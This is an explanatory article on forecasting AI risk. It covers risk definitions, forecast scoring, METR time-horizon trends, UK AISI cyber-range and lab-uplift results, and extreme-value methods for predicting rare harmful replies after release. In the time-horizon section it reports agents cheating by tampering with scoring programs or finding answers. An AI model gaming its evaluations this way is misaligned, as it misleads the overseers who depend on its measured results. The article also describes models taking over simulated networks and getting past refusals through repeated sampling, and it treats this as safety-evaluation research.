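# Forecasting AI risk: trend projections, risk models and scenarios

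## What it means to forecast the risk of an AI system

Forecasting AI risk means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause harm, how large that harm would be, and how both will change in the coming years. AI developers do this when deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, and officials do it when writing rules for developers. Some researchers extrapolate measured trends in what AI systems can do. Others test a system before release to infer how often it will fail afterwards, count past incidents, question experts, model the steps that lead from a capability to a harm, or describe possible futures. The field is young, and although the European Union's code of practice for advanced models calls for developers to model risk with "state of the art" methods, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no agreement on what those methods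 are.

### Risk as three questions

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it (Kaplan, 1997, *The Words of Risk Analysis*). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a definition from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which holds that to ask about a risk is to ask three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be?

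An answer to the three questions is one row in a table. Kaplan's own illustration is a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01% and damage of $100,000, two injuries and some embarrassment for the company. A full analysis has many rows, one for each kind of mishap, and the risk is the whole table. In symbols:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a way for things to go wrong, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage.

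Engineers often prefer to express risk as a single number. TU Delft's online textbook page *Definition of Risk* gives the common short definition, probability multiplied by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick call this misleading, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of losing $2 million next year to AI-assisted fraud and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 billion to an AI-assisted break-in. Multiplying gives $1 million for each, but the bank can cover the fraud from its profits, while the break-in might bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick instead say "probability and consequence", and they draw the table as a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the chance of losing at least that much. If the two events cannot both happen, this bank's curve shows a 50.1% chance of losing at least $2 million and a 0.1% chance of losing at least $1 billion.

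Kaplan and Garrick use a family of curves to show how uncertain the analyst is about the curve. Because the analyst does not know exactly how often each mishap occurs, they state a range, for instance 90% confidence that losses of this size occur no more than once in 200 years. Where data are thin, the curves lie far apart, so a reader can see the uncertainty.

Risk in this sense also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man whose enemies put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Two forecasters can therefore give different estimates without either making a reasoning error, though they ought to converge if they share all their evidence.

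### Hazard and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to a person crossing it in a rowboat but a small risk to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Removing the probabilities from the table of risks leaves a list of possible mishaps and their damage, which describes the hazard.

A model that can write exploit code (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) is a hazard in the same way. It causes no loss unless someone with a motive gets access to the model, finds a target that still runs the flawed software, and gets past the target's defences. The same exploit would be useless if every customer installed the software maker's fix, but may cause large losses if half the customers are small clinics that update once a year.

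Touzet and colleagues complain that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring capabilities. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk estimate, because the score doesn't measure how much harm a system might cause or how likely that harm is. Jackson and colleagues also distinguish capability scores from risk estimates. The scores still matter, because a reliable finding that a model cannot write a working exploit would rule out that path to harm, whatever attackers wanted. If the model can write one, nearly everything else about the risk remains to be estimated.

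### Forecast, projection and scenario

People make at least four kinds of statement about future risk, and they are easy to mix up. The examples that follow use invented figures and concern how much money people and firms will lose to AI-assisted fraud in 2028.

"There is a 30% chance that losses in 2028 will exceed $20 billion" is a forecast. It gives a probability, an outcome and a date. For someone to be able to check it in 2029, the forecaster also has to name the statistics that will settle it and define which losses count as AI-assisted. Defining this is hard because incident records often leave AI's role unclear.

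"If banks have not begun to delay large transfers by the end of 2027, the chance is 45%" is a conditional forecast. It applies only if the condition is met, so nobody can score it if the banks do introduce the delay. The gap between 30% and 45% also does not measure what the delay would achieve, since banks might not introduce it because fraud is already falling, or because they are badly run in other ways too.

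A projection continues a measured trend under stated assumptions. If losses were $5 billion in 2024 and double every two years, they reach $20 billion in 2028. That calculation is correct whether or not the doubling continues, and the person who made it may even think continued doubling improbable. To turn the projection into a forecast, someone has to judge how likely the assumptions are, which can't be read off the trend line.

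A scenario is a coherent description of how things might go. For example, voice cloning becomes cheap enough by 2028 for gangs to phone pensioners in their grandchildren's voices. Banks respond by holding transfers for a day, and losses peak in the spring and then fall. The writer need not say how likely this is. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to happen as told, so a persuasive scenario can be very improbable. It can still be useful in other ways, such as showing a regulator that the one-day delay matters more than the quality of the cloned voice.

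Writing about AI uses the word "scenario" in two senses. The story above is a scenario in the first sense, a possible future of the world. Risk analysts often mean something much narrower. Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as a chain of events, in logical order, that leads from one hazard to one concrete harm. For example, a criminal clones a director's voice and telephones a clerk, the clerk skips the usual check, and the bank releases the money. Each row in Kaplan and Garrick's table is a chain of this kind. The two senses are connected because the probability of a chain depends on which future it occurs in. In the future where banks hold transfers for a day, the last step fails more often.

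### Scoring a forecast

Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of confidence, so it can apply to an event that will happen once or never. They distinguish it from frequency, which is the result of repeated trials. To set the scale, they imagine someone blindfolded drawing a coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632, whether it is a horse winning a race or a war breaking out, means being as confident that it will happen as that the coupon will be number 632 or lower.

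A single outcome can hardly prove a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one case in ten. A long record is more informative because it shows whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happened, about seven in ten of those given a 70% chance, and so on.

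The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. The average score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Suppose that ten of a hundred possible events occur. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance and one who gives 100% to the ten that occur and 0% to the rest are both perfectly calibrated, but the first averages 0.09 and the second 0.

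It takes many events to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose a third person had answered 1% to all hundred questions, understating the danger tenfold. Their average score would be about 0.098, hardly worse than the 0.09 of the forecaster who had the rate right. Comparing them on any single question will usually mislead, because nine times in ten the event does not happen and the 1% forecast scores better. This is a problem for the study of AI risk, because the outcomes that worry people most may occur once or not at all. Confidence in a forecast of them has to rest on the forecaster's record with other questions, or on the reasoning behind the forecast.

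### Two older traditions

Nuclear analysts faced the same lack of precedent long before AI. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* traces the search for the probability of a reactor accident from early in the Cold War to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). American commercial reactors had then run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, so there was no accident rate to look up. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team instead broke the accident into parts. Using diagrams known as event trees and fault trees, they started from an initial failure such as a burst pipe, traced which safety systems would have to fail next, and estimated each system's odds of failing from data on pumps, valves and operators' errors. This approach became known as probabilistic risk assessment. The team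 estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for each reactor, or a yearly chance of 1 in 200 for the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980.

The study was harshly received, as Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts in a short piece also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*. Officials had wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and the executive summary stated the low odds more confidently than the data allowed. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, in 1979. It involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the danger.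 The method's reputation recovered. The accident had vindicated the team's account of how a reactor might fail, but one accident could do little to show that the low odds were right.

Scenario planning grew out of the study of nuclear war, another event without precedent. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. There he told stories about how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. The magazine strategy+business credits Leo Rosten, an acquaintance of Kahn's in the film world, with suggesting the name "scenarios". By the mid-1960s Kahn's method had become unwieldy, producing dozens of possible forecasts at a time, often with mainframe computers. Pierre Wack, a planner at the French subsidiary of the oil company Shell, sought out Kahn and, with Ted Newland, made scenarios part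 of Shell's planning.

Scenarios may have carried Shell through the oil crisis of the 1970s while its competitors floundered, as WikiEducator's *A brief history* and the usual account have it, but nobody can know how Shell would have done without them. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios from its first exercise in 1967, says Shell also used them to answer arguments about oil from OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, and from the Club of Rome. Wellock's officials had a case to make as well. It helps to know who commissioned a risk estimate or a scenario, and what they hoped it would show.

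### Why an AI system is harder than a reactor

Rasmussen's team thought it unlikely that they had missed an important accident. They knew every significant source of radioactivity in a plant. They also knew that any of the thousands of possible accidents could cause a large release only if the fuel melted, and they understood the physics of melting. Nobody can draw up a similarly complete list of accidents for a general-purpose AI model, which is the first of three differences that Jackson and colleagues describe. The same model may write software, advise on chemistry and answer a bank's customers, and no single event is common to all the harms it could cause. Developers also can't work out the possible failures from a design, because training fits the model's internal workings to data and engineers do not design them part by part.

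Critics of the reactor study had already objected that no list of accidents is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a row to the table for everything that nobody had thought of. They argued that its probability can be estimated too, using the fact that nothing in that row has happened in all the years of operation so far. This works well for a machine that stays the same, but AI capabilities change fast, and a year without a disaster from one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. The reactor study itself warned against multiplying its odds by 1,000 to get the danger from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because it expected later reactors to differ from those of 1975 and to be safer. A new AI model could be more or less dangerous than the last, since it may have better safeguards and also be more useful to a criminal.

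AI risk is also hard to forecast because the harm depends on what users and defenders do. To estimate deaths from a reactor accident, Rasmussen's team calculated 140,000 combinations of the size of the release, the weather and the number of people exposed. Attackers, unlike the weather, adapt to defences. Touzet and colleagues point out that a gang whose first hundred fraudulent emails fail will write the next one differently, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent trials will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Defenders also learn, sometimes with the help of the same models, so a forecast of the losses has to include a guess about which side learns faster.

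## Projecting dangerous capabilities from measured trends

One way to forecast a hazard is to measure the same capability in successive AI models and extend the trend. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, work poorly for this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon get nearly everything on a new benchmark right. Researchers then write a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put easy and hard tests on one scale by rating each task by the time it takes a skilled person.

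### From working hours to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's procedure. METR timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from three collections. The easiest has 66 pieces of a programmer's work that each take one to thirty seconds, and the hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems that can take an expert eight hours. AI agents, meaning models that can run programs and use other tools, then attempted the same tasks.

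Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that they usually have the skill for each single step and fail at stringing many steps together. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% success rate, which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take only minutes.

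The same curve also gives the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which can be far shorter than its 50% horizon. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.6, and extending the curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about two minutes. This last figure is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Under that assumption, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

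Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar because the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. He is right about an employer who wants dependable work, but the success rate that matters depends on the harm. A criminal who can easily repeat a break-in attempt might be content with 10%, while one who gets a single chance before the defenders notice needs a much higher rate.

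METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. Extending the line amounts to using this formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They calculated that, if their results carried over to real software work, within five years AI systems would be able to do many tasks that take a person a month.

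### A year ahead

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table shows how the choice of period affects the projection by applying the formula to a starting horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports this as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The results are illustrative and don't indicate which doubling time will hold.

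| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to reach a work month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | 11 months |

The choice of period changes the one-year projection nearly fivefold, and the gap widens each year after that. Dates are less sensitive to this choice, since the slowest line takes a little over twice as long as the fastest to reach a work month or any other task length. A forecaster who has to use a trend line can therefore more safely give a range of dates, such as "between early 2027 and early 2028", than a number of hours for a given day.

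The starting point of the projection is even less certain than the growth rate. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 131 days, that range becomes 35 to 455 hours after a year.

No choice of period is neutral. A long period includes more models, but the earliest, such as GPT-2, could barely write a coherent paragraph, and their rate of improvement may have little bearing on current methods. A short period reflects current methods but includes few models, and analysts are tempted to start it where the line is steepest. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, takes a more disciplined approach by fitting a line only to models released before a chosen date and comparing its predictions with later measurements. The paper also resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range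 of dates for each task length. It acknowledges that this range leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

The uncertainty in the measured trend is large. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and both changes made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The two fits also use slightly different sets of models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

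Human time may also be an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI system rises in step with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with a horizon of an hour. Part of the fast growth in those years may have come from using human time as the measure. That can't explain growth since then, because later models have had to improve on longer tasks, where difficulty rises faster with human time.

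In November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. The work-week figure allows a crude check of the three lines in the table, which reach about 25, 37 and 62 hours by Astra's release, about seven months after Opus 4.6. A 40-hour week is closest to the middle line, which starts in 2023. But the figure is third-hand, the tasks have changed again, and the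 12-hour starting point was very noisy.

### Cyber attacks and laboratory protocols

METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, runs a similar series on a skill that could cause harm much more directly. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit security weaknesses, for instance by working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses experts' measured times for more than a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

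In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate implies almost threefold growth in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

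AISI had checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure was stable because the models in the sample fit a similar trend. That did not guarantee that later models would fit it too, and the check gave no warning that the next two would depart from it.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. In the spring of 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Neither range had defenders. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model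 solved it the first time AISI used it.

AISI announced that result on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI wrote that it had no evidence that the acceleration since April 2026 would slow.

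The range is more like a real attack than the short tasks are, but its success rates are much worse for making projections. One model fails every time and the next succeeds every time, so there is a threshold somewhere between them but no trend to extrapolate. The cost figures are more useful. If AISI runs later models on the same range, it can track the falling price of a successful attack even after the success rate has stopped changing.

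AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced AI systems over two years. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI models are almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch) as non-experts who have only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI help can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

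"Five times" measures uplift, the increase in people's success that is due to AI help. Uplift is a more direct indicator of harm than a model's own score, but a ratio alone doesn't show the baseline. Increases from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second would put far more people within reach of a working protocol. A single ratio also can't give a doubling time, so projecting uplift would require repeating the experiment with similar novices on successive generations of models. Transformer reports rapid improvement on dangerous biological and chemical tasks, but novices' success may not rise as fast as models' scores, because novices may still fail at lab work such as pipetting.

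### When the hard tasks run out

To find the middle of a model's curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model solves nearly everything, the benchmark is saturated, and the results show that the horizon is long but not how long. A small sample makes this worse. Suppose a set includes six very long tasks and a model solves them all. A model that could do 95% of all tasks of that length would solve all six about 74% of the time, and one that could do only 80% would still do so 26% of the time. Solving all six therefore does little to distinguish the two models.

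AISI is almost in this position. Its cyber set has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit lets AISI continue the series, but it now measures what models can do with a small token budget, and an attacker might have a large one. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges and thinks that more would improve results.

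METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its own task set as "nearly saturated" soon after its expansion. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. The old tasks can still measure progress if testers require 80% or 95% success, as Marcus suggests, but AISI already requires 80%, and its series still reached the ceiling.

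Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. An agent may pass a task by tampering with the scoring program or finding the answers, and METR dropped some tasks that made this too easy. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the success curve at modest task lengths, while counting them as successes leaves so few failures that the estimated horizon is far longer than any task METR has. The high estimate is more than four doublings above the low one, equivalent to over a year and a half of progress at 131 days per doubling.

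Risk analysts have no obvious right way to count successes that a model gets by tampering with the scoring. These successes don't show that the model can do the task, so counting them overstates the skill that METR set out to measure. But the tampering may itself take skill, and a model that gets around its instructions poses a different kind of hazard.

The natural way to raise a test's ceiling is to add longer tasks, as METR did in its November update. Each increase in length makes testing more expensive, because a person needs a month to complete a month-long task so that it can be timed, and several people should attempt it. METR has also tried a measure without a fixed ceiling, the "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a person cost the same for the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that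 budget and more expensive above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from an AI model suggested that a 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Agents won't exhaust the contest as they would a list of tasks, because a faster run is nearly always conceivable. But this is only one contest, and METR calls the human cost very uncertain.

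### Faster, steady or slower

Much of the evidence for an accelerating trend comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there examining unpublished test results and interviewing staff. It concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

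METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models in research, though it stresses how uncertain that share is. If the estimate is roughly right, the straight line on the logarithmic chart should curve upward. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a better model does more of the work on its successor, which then arrives sooner and does even more of the work on the next one. The doubling time d in the formula would therefore shrink with each generation, and every projection that holds it fixed would be too low.

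Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

Progress can look steadier when judged only by public models. Zvi Mowshowitz firmly believes it is accelerating, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he grants that public results alone fit a steady trend with one step up at Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Marcus points to a chart by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos is not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find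 that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This conflicts in part with METR's account, which rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause at Anthropic, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because of the redactions.

If higher spending caused the acceleration, it will last only as long as developers can keep increasing their spending. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister in a letter on 30 November 2026 that AI research by AI systems could speed up progress sharply in 2027. They added that shortages of computing power and fresh training data, and models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that judgement because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several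 times during the review.

Another argument for expecting slower progress is that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that a program can score every METR task, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. He adds that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. If METR's human testers took twice as long as typical experts would, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is unaffected. The doubling time is wrong, however, if untidiness hurts models more on long tasks than on short ones.

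Naam compares estimates based on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's own records of success on real tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for vague instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Some gap was to be expected, since people who already know a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which matters more for projections. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings and would delay the projected dates by a year or two, but a growing gap would mean that the horizon on real work is lengthening more slowly than the benchmark trend.

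OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own researchers' tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures allow a rough check on Naam's claim. If success follows METR's logistic curve and each group of tasks is at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours. That is a doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

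So both camps can find support in the same four percentages. Agents are improving quickly at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slowly at finishing short ones nearly every time. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie well below the shortest tasks in the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers who trust an agent more are likely to give it harder work.

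METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As Newsroom America notes, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and works best where a program can check the answer. Optimists and sceptics about the trend line disagree mainly about whether gains in coding and mathematics carry over to work that is harder to check.

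For now, forecasters have good reason to expect AI capabilities to keep growing fast on tasks with a checkable result, with a doubling time between three and seven months. Breaking into a computer network is such a task, because the attacker knows at once whether it has worked. The same doubling time is less reliable for running a long fraud against a suspicious victim, where success is harder to check.

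### From a projected hazard to a harm

Even a correct projection of cyber capability would describe only a hazard, and the "Zero Energy" result shows how much more is needed to estimate losses. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no security team monitored it or responded to the attack. A standard Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A fault in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

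Some of the differences may make the results understate what AI could do against real networks. The simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI also calls its results a floor, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the models' progress changes their risk calculations. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided,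 but he did not say what share.

One of Haigh's projections relates more closely to harm, because it concerns who will have the capability. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the leading models by four to six months. Haigh therefore expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. The damage they do will depend partly on how many organisations have by then followed his advice to fix known flaws within hours instead of days. AISI's test did not cover how quickly organisations fix flaws, and Help Net Security notes that it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

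## Predicting rare failures in use from tests before release

Developers usually estimate how often a new model will misbehave by sending it test queries and counting the bad replies. This works poorly for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of producing one. Over 100 million queries from the public, the same model should give about 100 dangerous replies. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in use.

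A test without failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 queries would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, so a developer who finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 failures in 100 million queries. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million test queries without a failure, and a person or a program has to judge every reply.

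When a test does produce failures, the developer can estimate the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on the same 90 prompts, using 9,000 replies from each model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its replies. Google's Gemma wrote almost none, but it failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore raises the estimate for GPT-OSS much more than the estimate for Gemma.

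Failures also differ in severity. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), an AI judge graded the errors of open-weight models, and the rate of catastrophic errors ranged from about 3,000 per million queries to about 63,000. These rates come directly from a test of 4,000 queries, where 3,000 per million is about 12 errors. The paper also fits a curve to the severities, but says the curve is not calibrated for extrapolation.

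### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from each test query by estimating its probability of producing a harmful reply, instead of only recording whether a single reply was harmful. They call this the query's elicitation probability. It can be small, as when a model refuses a request 999 times and complies on the thousandth try. Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the largest elicitation probabilities. A million queries will include stranger ones than a thousand, so the highest elicitation probability in use will probably exceed the highest in the test, and they forecast by how much.

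The developer first estimates p, the elicitation probability, for every test query. One way is to sample many replies and count the harmful ones. A cheaper way is to calculate how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence. The developer then converts each p to a score, which rises with p:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Next, the developer takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

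log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and a and b are the line's slope and intercept. To forecast the worst query among n, the developer finds the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n and converts that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale. They support this choice by analogy with how models improve during training, but don't claim to prove it.

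For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply and the tenth-worst has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Extending a line through these two points gives the worst query a predicted chance of about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries, 1 in 60 among 100,000 and 1 in 15 among a million. Even if the developer saw no harmful replies in the test, it should expect some user to send a query that gets one after a few tries.

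Small probabilities also add up without any such query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 86%.

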